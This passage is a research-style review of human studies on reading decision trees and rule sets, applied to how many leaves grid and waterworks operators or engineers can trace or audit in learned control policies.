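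This matters for designed variables, such as the distance to the nearest target in Farooq and Iqbal's drone policies, because each one is a new idea for the reader to learn. These variables may be easier to learn in practice than the alien weather concepts were, because operators already think in terms of many such quantities. Lage and colleagues mention an earlier study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster.

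The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they believe this made the effects of complexity show up in response times. They also removed everyone who kept failing the practice questions and analysed times only for correct answers, so a person who got lost in a ten-line rule set and gave up added nothing to the average time. The stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that patient people can cope with longer rules. An operator can't take an extra half a minute during an alarm flood, so the same difficulty might well cause mistakes there, though nobody in these experiments worked against a deadline.

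*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested people on decision trees, logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and neural networks. It measured a model's size by the number of operations needed to compute one output. As that number rose, people became slower and less accurate. Together with the results from the business students, this makes it hard to claim that accuracy generally stays stable as models grow.

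The kind of question again had a strong effect. In Lage and colleagues' size experiment, participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge whether a change mattered than to simulate an output, and they got it wrong significantly more often. They only had to consider one change, which the researchers had picked. An investigator looking for the smallest change that would have prevented a fault has to find candidate changes first.

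### Reading from the screen and from memory

In all of the experiments above, people could see the tree or rules while they worked, but operators may have to act on what they remember from training. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested both situations in *Rules or Weights?*, with 340 online participants who predicted a neural network's output. The network used six measurements to classify wines by quality, or mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The researchers hid the meaning of the two categories so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

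Some participants learned about the network from a decision tree two or three tests deep. Others learned from a list of weights, one for each measurement, and a third group sometimes saw the tree and sometimes the weights. In each of the first 40 trials, participants predicted the network's output and then found out the right answer. The explanation was on the screen in some of these trials and hidden in others.

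With the tree on the screen, people were right in 78.7% of the mushroom trials and 74.8% of the wine trials. When they had to remember it, accuracy fell to 63.9% in both, where guessing would give 50%. People who had learned from weights did about equally well with and without them. Their accuracy on the mushrooms (65.6%) was lower than with a visible tree, but their accuracy on the wines (72.3%) was higher than with a remembered tree. *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018) describes a similar drop in a test with 16 people, who sorted database entries using patterns taken from a decision tree. They identified the top entries well while they could see the patterns and significantly worse from memory.

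A tree of depth three can be too much to remember, even though it has at most eight leaves and fits easily on a screen. Operators who need to predict what a policy will do probably need to see the tree as they do so.

Scores with a visible tree were lower than the 97.6% for the animals partly because the trees agreed with the neural network in only 90% of the chosen cases, so a person who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90%. Numerical thresholds, unfamiliar measurements and less experienced readers may explain the rest of the gap. The larger trees and longer lists of weights made no significant difference compared with the smaller ones, but this is little evidence about size in general because the trees compared had only two and three tests.

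In another 40 trials, the participants had to change one measurement to flip the network's output. For the wines, people who had learned from the tree succeeded in 26.8% of the trials, compared with 43.6% for those who had learned from weights. For the mushrooms, the difference was not significant. A computer model that Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted to the answers suggests that in about 43% of the trials, people with the tree took the shortcut of changing whichever measurement came to mind most easily.

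But distillation is a second explanation for these failures. People with the tree made cautious changes, probably aiming just past the threshold they had seen or remembered. The network's boundary was often somewhere else, so a change that was correct according to the tree failed to change the network's output. In the researchers' model, larger changes succeeded more often for the same reason. An auditor would have this problem with a tree that only explains a network. If the tree itself controls the plant, its thresholds are the real ones, and the 26.8% is too pessimistic.

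### Predicting without knowing the rule

Most of these experiments treat correct prediction as a sign that people understand the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a study of 200 online participants. Each participant saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a coloured band marking the part of each curve that determined its class. A peak there meant one class and a valley the other, but nobody told the participants this. After 20 practice curves with feedback, they predicted the class of 20 more and then described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

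Of the 51 people who always saw the coloured bands in the right place, 23 predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. Nine described a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern.

The study used curves, not trees, and Baer and colleagues point out that an abstract shape is hard to put into words. A person with a tree on the screen can at least read the tests aloud. But that person can easily follow a path to the right leaf without forming any idea of what the other leaves do, and a prediction test would not reveal this. Passing such a test shows that an operator can trace and predict, but not that the operator could state that the pump never runs when the tank is full.

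Asking people whether they understand is even less reliable. In the group with the worst explanations, where the band covered only 55% of the relevant part of the curve, people predicted with 52.5% accuracy, barely better than chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) gave 50 online participants written explanations of a prediction of heart disease, based on trees with 6 to 10 leaves. Some explanations described only the path for one patient, and others listed all the rules that lead to a high risk. The participants then picked out the patient features that mattered to the model. They made more errors when the explanations were more complex, but their ratings of how well they understood did not change significantly. The explanations from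 larger trees also contained statements that seemed to contradict common sense, such as a high risk despite a healthy weight, so size was not the only difference.

Ratings were less misleading for the animal trees and the alien rule sets, where people generally gave worse ratings to the questions that took them longer. But a feeling that a tree is readable is weak evidence that a person can audit it, including when engineers judge their own trees by looking at them.

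### Where the tested sizes stop

People took longer to predict outputs, work out what would have to change and check statements when the models were larger. It is less certain that size also causes mistakes. Larger models led to more mistakes among the business students and in the test that counted operations, but size had no clear effect on mistakes in the animal survey or the alien study. In the animal survey, people made the most errors when they had to search a whole tree for an exception. The number of leaves seemed to matter more in that task than in the others, but with only eight questions the trend was not statistically significant.

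The trees in these experiments are small mostly for practical reasons. Piltaver and colleagues limited the size of theirs to keep the text legible. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* includes neural networks with more than 100 operations, which people consistently failed to work through, but no trees or regressions of comparable size, because those might have been too large for the display. It is therefore unclear whether people failed because of the number of operations or the type of model. Sivaprasad and colleagues obtained a tree with 19 leaves from their full set of patients, then fitted smaller trees to parts of the data because they needed several trees with similar structures.

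The experiments also used short tasks. In the reader test for *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), which compared trees with rule lists and rule sets, participants were told to skip any question they could not answer in about two minutes. That is too short to show how an engineer would check a whole policy, which might take days and could involve taking notes, dividing the tree among colleagues, or getting tired and careless.

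*RuleMatrix* (2018) tested a slightly larger model, a list of 20 rules with one to three conditions each. Nine people aged 22 to 30 used a visual display to answer 12 questions about the list. They finished in under 15 minutes on average and were mostly right, but needed extra time for a question that made them search and compare several rules. So this small, young group could manage 20 rules with a good display. Since they all saw the same list, the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with 40 rules.

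How far these results must be extrapolated depends on whether the audit covers a single decision or the whole tree. The longest path had seven tests in the animal trees and has 18 in the grid controller, so estimating the time needed to trace one of the controller's decisions means extrapolating by a factor of less than three. The controller's whole tree has 100 leaves, about nine times as many as the largest animal tree. The drone policies with about 1,800 leaves have more than 160 times as many.

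## Experiments with control policies, and the missing evidence on operators

In the experiments described so far, a participant's answer had no effect on the next animal or alien. A controller's action, however, changes the state of the plant, which determines the controller's next action.

This can hide a fault for hours. In the pump tree from the first section, the pump stays off when the price is €120 and the pressure is 3.4 bar. Suppose the price stays there all evening, the tank drops from 60% at six o'clock by ten percentage points an hour, and the pressure holds up until the tank is nearly empty. An operator who asks at seven, eight and nine o'clock why the pump is off will get the same sensible answer each time, that power is expensive and the pressure is high enough. By the time the pressure falls and the pump starts, the town has almost no water in reserve. *Towards reconciling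 usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) makes the general point that wrong actions in these systems often give no clear sign at the time, and people see the consequences only in hindsight.

Other faults arise when control alternates between leaves. When power is cheap, the same tree stops the pump at 95% full and restarts it as soon as the level drops below that, so the pump will keep switching on and off. Both leaves look reasonable on their own. Engineers usually prevent this by setting a lower level for starting than for stopping, but a tree can do that only if it can test whether the pump is already running. Kley-Holsteg's pumping policy includes the previous decision in its state, which would make such a test possible but would make the tree larger.

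To predict what a controller will do over the next hour, a reader has to find the action in the tree, estimate its effect on the plant, and start again at the root with the new state. The estimate requires knowledge of the plant that the tree doesn't provide. Errors can also add up over several steps. If people traced each step as accurately as Piltaver and colleagues' respondents classified animals (97.6%), and always knew the next state, they would get ten steps in a row right about 78% of the time, assuming independent errors. That figure is too pessimistic for an operator at a running plant, whose instruments show the true state after each step, but it is more relevant to an engineer working through a scenario on paper.

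### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay tested how well people could predict a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. They recruited 231 people through Mechanical Turk and showed them a one-minute video of the car. The participants watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. They then answered the same four questions with a description of the car's policy in front of them.

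All the descriptions were of the same policy. Some people saw it as a decision tree and others as a program of if-else statements. The rest read it as text, either a basic version that a template generated from the tree or a simplified version with indented lines.

People predicted better with the tree than with the text. They got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people given the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people given the basic text, after adjusting for how well they had done without a description. A second score rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised confidence in wrong ones. The tree and the program both improved this score more than the simplified text did.

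Yet the participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program harder to use than any other format, and the format did not significantly affect their trust in the car. An engineer who asks operators which format they prefer could therefore choose one that makes the policy harder to predict.

The best format also depended on the reader's experience with computer science, though only 46 participants reported having any. People with little experience did relatively better with the simplified text, while those with more did relatively better with the tree and the program. The opening video showed the car either crashing or reaching a finish line, with the same policy driving in both cases. Participants who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the system, but Tambwekar and Gombolay found no effect on their prediction scores. That is mildly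 encouraging for investigators, who usually start reading a policy because something has gone wrong.

The tree was only three tests deep and had eight leaves, the largest size allowed in the collection of 200 driving policies it came from. People had specified these policies themselves, so the tree was not a copy of a neural controller. A person who specifies a policy will probably put the tests in an order that makes sense to other people, which a tree-fitting program is not built to do. The experiment shows that format matters at eight leaves, but it does not show whether the tree would keep its advantage at 80, when the text would run to several pages and the diagram might no longer fit on a screen.

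### Working out a learned policy by hand

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies learned by trial and error. During training, their trees blend the two sides of every test, so standard methods for training neural networks can adjust the whole tree at once. Afterwards, the program turns each blended test into a yes-or-no test on one variable.

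Fifteen people answered an online questionnaire about a tree, a rule list and a simplified neural network that each keep a pole upright on a moving cart. For each controller, they worked out the action in five states by hand, then rated how easy the controller was to read and follow. At balancing the pole, the tree averaged 499.5 points out of 500 and the rule list averaged 414.

People rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network, and were significantly faster with them, even though the researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier and less frustrating. When shown the full network at the end, participants consistently said they would have abandoned the task if they had been given that version. That network had no hidden layers, so even a very simple network can be exhausting to work through by hand.

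The sample of fifteen people is small, but each person used all three formats, which strengthens the comparison somewhat. Silva and colleagues report ratings and times but not how many predictions were right, so people may have been quick and wrong. None of the trained trees had more than 32 leaves.

### Why the current path is a poor guide to the next action

Only one of these experiments used a tree distilled from another policy. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used DAgger to copy the behaviour of simulated rescue workers, an engineer who clears rubble and a medic who treats victims. They then asked 29 university students to predict a worker's next move, first without an explanation of its current move and then with one.

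Some explanations listed in words each test on the path through the tree. In others, a language model described the same path in ordinary prose. The odds of a correct prediction were about 18 times as high with the language model's explanations as with the lists of tests, and about four times as high as with no explanation. These figures suggest that the lists may have made predictions less accurate than no explanation did, though the researchers did not test that comparison directly. The language model's explanations did about as well as a human expert's.

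A likely reason for the poor result is that a path explains the current action, while the next action may come from a different leaf. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they had GPT-4 predict moves from its own explanations. For workers that put rescue first, its predictions were right in 80% of cases when the worker was some way from its goal, but in 40% when the worker was about to reach it. Once the rubble is gone, the tests that led to clearing it are of little use for predicting the next action.

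A control room could display only the active path of a large tree, which would reduce 100 leaves to a handful of tests. That should be enough to trace one decision, but an operator who wants to know what the controller will do next also needs to see the neighbouring branches.

Having a language model rewrite the path isn't safe either, because the students could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. In interviews, some said that an explanation didn't fit the worker's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the accurate one. Anyone auditing with such a summary would have to check it against the tree.

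All three experiments compared formats at a single policy size, so the evidence on how difficulty grows with size still comes from studies that used tasks about animals, aliens and credit applications.

### What grid operators see instead

A limited search found no experiment in which power grid operators read a learned policy as a tree, a rule set or a formula. The search did not cover operators of chemical plants, buildings or traffic systems, so such studies may exist for those operators.

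One obstacle is that few control rooms have this kind of software. NESO, the British electricity system operator, reviewed tools that reduce overloads by changing how the grid is connected. It found that they were still used only in test environments or gave control rooms only limited support, and that their user interfaces were underdeveloped.

GridOptions, the planning tool from the first section, is one of the first AI-based tools in a grid control room. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, developed it for part of its 110-kilovolt network with nine controllable substations. According to *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, the software calculates the power flows for the relevant ways of connecting these substations and searches for good sequences of connections, called strategies, for the following day. The search uses conventional optimisation, not a neural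 controller.

Operators compare the strategies in a table. For each time step, it shows the heaviest line loading, both with everything working and after the worst single failure. It also shows the number of substations to switch and the number of open busbar couplers, the switches that join busbars within a substation. Yellow and red mark loadings above the warning thresholds. Operators can also look up the effect of each possible failure, or see the switches drawn in the style of their usual control software.

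So the operators see a plan and its expected consequences, but not a rule that covers every state. This is more useful for tomorrow's forecast than a policy tree, which gives actions but not their effects. It is less useful if the forecast is wrong, because the table doesn't show what the software would have proposed in other conditions.

The developers also kept the plans simple. GridOptions never opens more than three couplers at once, and it favours plans with few switching times. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) likewise includes the number of switching actions among its planning method's four objectives, alongside line loading. These measures limit the complexity of the plans operators carry out, but not of the procedure that chooses them.

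Even after filtering, the search produced about 20 to 30 strategies a day. Viebahn and colleagues warn that a new set every day could overload operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it. The calculations could also take too long. The first version in the control room therefore used a fixed shortlist, which the team planned to update about once a month after reviewing the new strategies with operators.

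This is the closest thing here to a size limit from a real control room, but it was a design decision, not a test result. The developers do not report how many strategies operators could learn in a day, and strategies cannot be converted into leaves. It does suggest that unfamiliarity is itself a burden. If the same applies to policies, operators might cope better with a large tree that stays the same for a year than with a small one that engineers retrain every week, though none of these studies tested this.

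Most evaluations of such tools with people seem to address other questions. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists a 2025 user-experience evaluation by Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues of an AI tool for grid congestion. It also describes test protocols from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power, rail and air traffic networks, as covering workload, trust and user experience. These are worth measuring, but as in the driving experiment, high ratings would not show that operators can predict a controller.

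### From the laboratory to the control room

Koster's (2025) master's thesis on GridOptions, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, provides some evidence on how operators work. Koster observed eight operators in a TenneT control room during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next. The study was small and exploratory, and nobody in it read a policy, but it shows some of the conditions in which operators would have to read one.

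In one incident, a line reached 110% of its limit although the forecast had shown no problem. The senior operator looked for remedies and took action when the loading reached 120%. Two ways of rerouting the power failed in simulation, so the operator isolated a section of the grid. This relieved the line but left the grid less able to withstand another failure. The operator then arranged for two producers to cut their output. While waiting for that to take effect, the operator looked for the cause, which was a plant producing 70 megawatts after declaring 0.

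The operator made the grid safe before finding out what had gone wrong. If a learned controller had caused the overload, the operator would probably have had little time to read its policy until the temporary fix was in place. At that point, an operator's work is closer to an investigator's, with more time but with the grid still at risk.

Time pressure probably lowers the limit for operators more than any other factor. Participants in the driving experiment could rewatch the video as often as they liked. In contrast, Koster found that during severe congestion, operators sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loading, and that extra information about longer-term issues was counterproductive. This supports the idea that time pressure lowers the limit, but doesn't show by how much. An operator in that position might have no use for more of the tree than the current action and a short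 reason for it.

*Alarms and competing tasks* should also lower the limit. Each operator has six screens and a shared wall of displays, and several overloads can occur at once. Operators constantly compare forecasts, weather, market prices and live measurements, so a tree would be one more thing to check. How much this would reduce the size of tree they can handle is conjecture.

Shift work is also untested in these studies. Tired people probably make more mistakes on long paths, but none of the studies compared the same readers rested and tired. At a handover, the incoming operator also has to pick up problems that began under someone else. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people predicted much less accurately from a remembered tree than from a visible one, which is a reason to keep the policy on the screen during handovers.

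*Domain knowledge* may raise the limit. Operators could see at a glance where problems were building up on the control room's large grid map, which looked like a tangle to outsiders. They might manage a larger tree than students could, particularly if it tests familiar things such as busbar connections. But they learned to read that map through long experience, and a decision tree looks nothing like it. Many operators on TenneT's regional grid started out as field workers. If they have little background in computing, a tree may have less of an advantage over simplified text for them, as Tambwekar and Gombolay's results suggest.

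Knowing the plant could also make people overlook faults. An operator who knows that a pump shouldn't run when the tank is full may assume that the policy follows the same rule, and miss the leaf that breaks it. This is conjecture as well, but an experiment could test it by inserting a fault that contradicts common practice.

Practice is the other reason to expect operators to do better. The driving experiment took 18 minutes on average, while an operator might work with the same policy for months. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest running such studies over several days, because people may adapt to a format they dislike at first. Operators also learn by trying things out. Koster saw them use simulations to test their own ideas about the state of the grid. However, Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that GridOptions does not let operators enter their own plans and compare them with its recommendations.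 A policy display that let operators change a state and see the resulting action could help them predict what a larger tree will do, though it would not help them check every leaf.

Most of these pressures apply to the operator on shift, so they are little help in estimating how many leaves an engineer can check before a policy goes into service.

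## Counting size and deriving a limit

An estimate for engineers needs a unit of size. Two trees with the same number of leaves can take very different amounts of work to read, depending on their shape and what the reader wants to know.

Take two trees with 16 leaves each. In the *balanced* tree, every path has four tests. In the *chain*, each test either ends at a leaf or hands over to the next test, so the leaves lie 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 15 tests below the root, with two leaves at the bottom. The average path length is 4 in the balanced tree. In the chain it is

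(1 + 2 + … + 15 + 15) / 16 = 135 / 16 ≈ 8.4.

This average counts every leaf once, although a plant may use some leaves all day and others once a year. *Weighted path length* corrects for that. If leaf *i* lies *d*ᵢ tests below the root and handles a share *w*ᵢ of all decisions, the average decision takes

Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

tests. Suppose each test in the chain settles half of the cases that reach it. Then half of all decisions take one test, a quarter take two, an eighth take three, and the sum comes to just under 2. The balanced tree still needs four tests every time. So the chain is about twice as slow to read as the balanced tree by one average and twice as quick by the other.

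| Measure | Balanced tree | Chain | What it tracks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 16 | 16 | checking the whole policy |
| Tests | 15 | 15 | checking the whole policy |
| Nodes (tests and leaves) | 31 | 31 | checking the whole policy |
| Depth | 4 | 15 | tracing the slowest decision |
| Average path length | 4 | 8.4 | tracing to a leaf picked at random |
| Weighted path length | 4 | about 2 | tracing a typical decision |
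| Conditions, with one rule per leaf | 64 | 135 | checking a rule set |

Researchers differ on whether to count leaves as nodes. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) counts only the tests, so a tree of depth *d* has at most 2^*d* − 1 nodes. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, count the leaves as well. The same tree can therefore be reported as having 15 nodes or 31.

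Unlike a tree, a sum of curves must be read in full to explain a single decision because, as *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* points out, every curve contributes to every decision. This applies to the sum of curves that Bruninx and colleagues fitted to their wind-farm controller.

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, measure a tree by the average number of tests a prediction passes through. They equate this with the average number of conditions per rule in the equivalent rule set. In the chain, the first average is 2 and the second is 8.4. The two averages are equal if all paths are the same length or all leaves handle equal shares of the cases, which is unlikely in a tree that runs a plant.

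The difference is probably large for Dmitruka and Freivalds's grid controller, where one leaf near the root covers 89.6% of the samples and the longest path has 18 tests. If we assume that leaf is three tests from the root, the weighted path length is at most 0.896 × 3 + 0.104 × 18, or about 4.6 tests.

A tree with a low weighted average can still have a dangerously deep leaf. The two leaves at the bottom of the chain each handle one decision in 32,768, and together they add less than 0.001 to the average. Faults often follow unusual states, so someone investigating a fault may well end up at such a leaf. Depth is therefore the safer measure for fault investigation.

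The size of a rule set needs to be measured by counting conditions. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes that each leaf of a tree corresponds to one rule. Those rules repeat the tests near the root, so 15 tests turn into 64 or 135 conditions. A rule list avoids the repetition in the chain, because a reader reaches a rule only after all the earlier ones have failed to match. It needs only 15 rules with one condition each, plus a default. The pump policy from the first section shows the same effect on a small scale, with three tests as a tree, four conditions as a rule list and six as a rule set.

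Other researchers compare different kinds of model by program size or running time. Jo and colleagues propose *decision complexity*, the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. This is the number of variables in a simple weighted sum, the number of connections in a neural network, and the total number of nodes in a tree. But the balanced tree uses only five of its 31 nodes, four tests and a leaf, to make a prediction, so for trees the measure describes the whole policy better than it describes one decision.

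None of these numbers measures very well how hard it is to find the smallest change of state that would change the action. That difficulty depends on how many leaves give a different action and how close they are to the current state. A tree with 100 leaves, only one of which starts the pump, may be easier to search than a tree with 16 leaves whose actions alternate.

### What a count leaves out

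In the 2014 position paper *Comprehensible Classification Models*, Alex Freitas objected to using size as the only criterion. Size describes a model's form but not its meaning, so two trees of equal size can differ greatly in how much sense they make to an expert. Freitas also cited evidence that people sometimes find a larger model easier to understand, and warned that experts may reject a very small model as too simple for the problem. One remedy Freitas discussed is to make models respect known one-way relationships. In a waterworks, for instance, a fuller tank should never be a reason to start the pump.

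The four-leaf pump tree can run the pump into a full tank. The repaired version has five leaves, so a designer who chose the smaller tree by size alone would choose the faulty one.

Counting tests also assumes that each one takes the same effort to read. In the trees of *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, each test applies a curve or a map to one or two variables. A path of three such tests may take longer to read than one of six ordinary tests. The paper calls oblique tests on more than two variables less interpretable because they are hard to draw.

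### Where the usual limits come from

Many papers on trees include a maximum size meant to keep the tree readable. Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, cite a paper by the psychologist Jacob Feldman and say that the most complex rules people can understand have a Boolean complexity of five to nine, depending on the person's ability. *Boolean complexity* is the number of times variables appear in the shortest formula equivalent to a rule. The pump policy has a complexity of four, because price appears twice in its shortest formula and pressure and tank level once each.

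In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman showed people drawings of amoebas with three or four yes-or-no features, divided into members and non-members of an invented species. After 10 to 20 seconds the drawings disappeared, and the participants classified all 8 or 16 possible amoebas from memory. Across 41 types of concept, performance fell steadily as complexity rose. Complexity and whether the smaller or the larger group carried the label "examples" together explained about half of the variation in performance. The paper does not report a limit of five to nine, or any other point at which understanding stops.

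Feldman's participants also had to discover the rule for themselves and remember it. Their task was more like that of an operator learning a controller's behavior by watching it than that of an engineer reading a tree on a screen.

Five to nine matches George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold "seven plus or minus two" chunks of information in short-term memory. The limit may have come from there, but this is a guess. Miller was careful about the number and, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, asked whether it was more than a coincidence that people can tell apart six or seven categories and also recall about as many chunks. Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to four plus or minus one, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, and *The Magical Mystery Four* gives three to five meaningful items for young adults.

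The estimate also depends on what people have to remember. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people could recall about eight digits or nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. It is hard to say which of these a branch of a decision tree most resembles. These are also limits on what people can hold in mind, whereas a reader with the tree on the screen can forget each test after passing it.

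*Mental Model Alignment* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a size limit from a memory limit. It cites Cowan for a limit of about four levels in *behaviour trees*, a related format that arranges plans and backup plans in levels. But Cowan counted items in memory, which are not the same as levels in a diagram.

The other limits have more practical origins, or none that their users give:

- *Three tests deep, or 8 leaves.* *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* uses this depth in an example to keep the tree compact.
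- *Four tests deep, or 16 leaves.* Nemecek and colleagues call this reasonable partly because the tree fits on an A4 page. They also wanted enough data in each leaf to train a further model there.
- *16 leaves.* Vos and Verwer set this maximum "to maintain interpretability" and report no test with readers.
- *32 rules with up to five conditions each, or a tree of depth five.* Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, base this on "cognitive simplicity", the idea that people make decisions with a few short rules. They did not measure comprehensibility, which they say would require experiments with people.
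- *Seven tests deep, or 128 leaves.* Al-Tamari and Kadour chose this depth to balance complexity against readability, again without testing readers.

Some small trees have been tested, but only on how well they control. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that seven tests were enough for a tree to perform close to the best possible policy in 8 of 13 small environments. Small trees often lose little performance, which is a good reason to try one first, but this result doesn't show that people would fail to read a tree with 20 tests. None of the limits above comes from an experiment that enlarged a tree until people could no longer read it.

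### Law and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act doesn't limit the number of leaves, rules or parameters either. Article 14, on human oversight, applies to high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article doesn't require a tree, so a provider could in principle comply with a neural network and a good display. A small tree could still fail to comply if operators cannot read it in time.

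Under the original Act, Article 14 would apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a provider should check the current consolidated text for the date.

Technical standards offer little more help. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related control systems, recommends limiting the size of software modules but sets no maximum for decision trees. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe grades the explanations a machine can give, regardless of the size of its policy. IChemE's figure of ten alarms in ten minutes describes how many alarms an operator can handle, not how large a policy they can audit. Industry-specific standards may contain their own limits.

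### Tracing one decision

No measured or official limit is available, so the best option is to extrapolate one from reading times for each audit separately. All the limits that follow are extrapolations.

Respondents in Piltaver and colleagues' study took an average of 17.8 seconds to classify an animal using trees two to seven tests deep. If a typical path had four tests and people spent all of that time on them, each test took about 4.5 seconds. At that rate, the grid controller's longest path, with 18 tests, would take about 80 seconds.

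An operator with one minute to spare could follow about 13 tests. In 24 seconds, as in the Iberian blackout, an operator could follow five and would have no time left to act on the result.

A tree with at most 13 tests per path can have up to 8,192 leaves if it is balanced, but only 14 if it is a chain. Doubling the leaves in a balanced tree adds just one test to each decision, or about 4.5 seconds. An engineer who wants operators to be able to trace decisions should therefore limit the tree's depth rather than its number of leaves.

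Accuracy might also fall on longer paths. The respondents classified 97.6% of the animals correctly. If their mistakes came from misreading single tests, and every test was equally likely to be misread, accuracy on a path of 18 tests would be about 90%. That estimate is probably too low, because path length had no effect on accuracy, at least up to seven tests.

### Checking every leaf

The work in the whole-policy check grows with the number of leaves. The table below assumes that visiting a leaf takes 17.8 seconds. Its last column assumes that an engineer checks 20 safety statements one at a time, visiting every leaf for each.

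| Leaves | One statement | Twenty statements |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| 1,024 | 5 hours | 100 hours |
| 1,800 | 9 hours | 180 hours |

These times could be wrong in either direction. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has ten tests on every path, so at 4.5 seconds per test, starting from the root each time would take nearly 13 hours. An engineer who works through the branches in order reads each of the 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves only once, which would take about two and a half hours at 4.5 seconds each. Many statements also rule out leaves quickly, as the one about the full tank ruled out three of the pump tree's four leaves.

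Time alone therefore doesn't make 1,024 leaves impossible to check. At 17.8 seconds per leaf for each statement, an engineer checking 20 statements could cover about 400 leaves in a 40-hour week. More people or more weeks would raise that number in proportion. It would fall just as quickly if the team retrained the controller every month and had to start again.

Accuracy is harder to extrapolate. If the engineer misreads 2.4% of leaves, as the respondents did with animals, she will misread about 25 of the 1,024. Some of these mistakes will be false alarms, which a second look should clear up. The dangerous mistake is to pass a faulty leaf. The chance of passing any particular faulty leaf doesn't depend on how many other leaves the tree has, as long as the engineer's attention lasts.

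A larger tree is still riskier, because it can contain more faults. If one leaf in 100 were faulty (an invented rate), a tree with 100 leaves would have one fault and a tree with 1,024 would have about ten. With a 2.4% error rate, the engineer would miss 0.02 faults on average in the smaller tree and 0.25 in the larger one. A second reader would reduce both figures, though two colleagues may well share the same misunderstanding of the plant.

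All of this assumes that the engineer knows which statement to check. Finding a fault that nobody has described is more like the discover task in the animal survey, where people got 27% of answers wrong in trees with at most 11 leaves. At that rate, the engineer would miss nearly three of the ten faults.

Even the experts got one in nine wrong, so the limit for one person doing an open-ended search without software may lie within or below the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested. That is much lower than the 400 leaves that reading time would allow for the 20 known statements.

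### Two controllers on one plant

Many plants have more than one controller. Suppose the waterworks adds a second one, which opens a valve to a lower reservoir whenever the tank is more than 90% full and power is cheap. Sharing water from a nearly full tank is sensible, and so is the pump tree's rule of filling the tank to 95% when power is cheap. But between 90% and 95% both rules apply, so the waterworks pays to pump water up and then lets it run down again. An engineer could approve every leaf of both trees without noticing this.

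To find such faults by reading, the engineer has to consider pairs of leaves. Two controllers with 32 leaves each have 64 leaves in total, which take 19 minutes to read separately at 17.8 seconds each. They have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, which would take five hours at the same rate. This is probably an underestimate, because each pair requires tracing two paths and then judging what the two actions do together. Three such controllers have 32,768 combinations, which would take 162 hours at that rate.

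Auditing two controllers together lowers the limit for each one. In one hour, an engineer could visit about 200 leaves of a single controller, or every pair of leaves from two controllers with 14 leaves each. Farooq and Iqbal's drone policies have about 1,800 leaves each, so two drones have more than three million pairs.

Many combinations of leaves can never occur. For example, no state can reach both a leaf that requires a price above €100 and one that requires a price below €80. If two balanced trees with 32 leaves each begin with the same test and threshold, half of the 1,024 pairs are impossible, leaving 512. If the next tests also match, 256 remain. Engineers can therefore make joint audits easier by having controllers share their first few tests. Thresholds that almost match help less, because the narrow band of states between them follows different branches in the two trees and still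 needs checking.

Combinations may also be harder to think about than their number suggests. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on the values of others. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and they did no better than chance with five. The researchers chose these problems because people cannot easily break them into smaller steps.

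An operator can follow a path through a tree one step at a time, so Halford's result doesn't imply a maximum depth of four. The result is more relevant to two controllers whose joint effect depends on tank level, price, pressure and demand at once. How well it carries over from graphs to controllers is untested.

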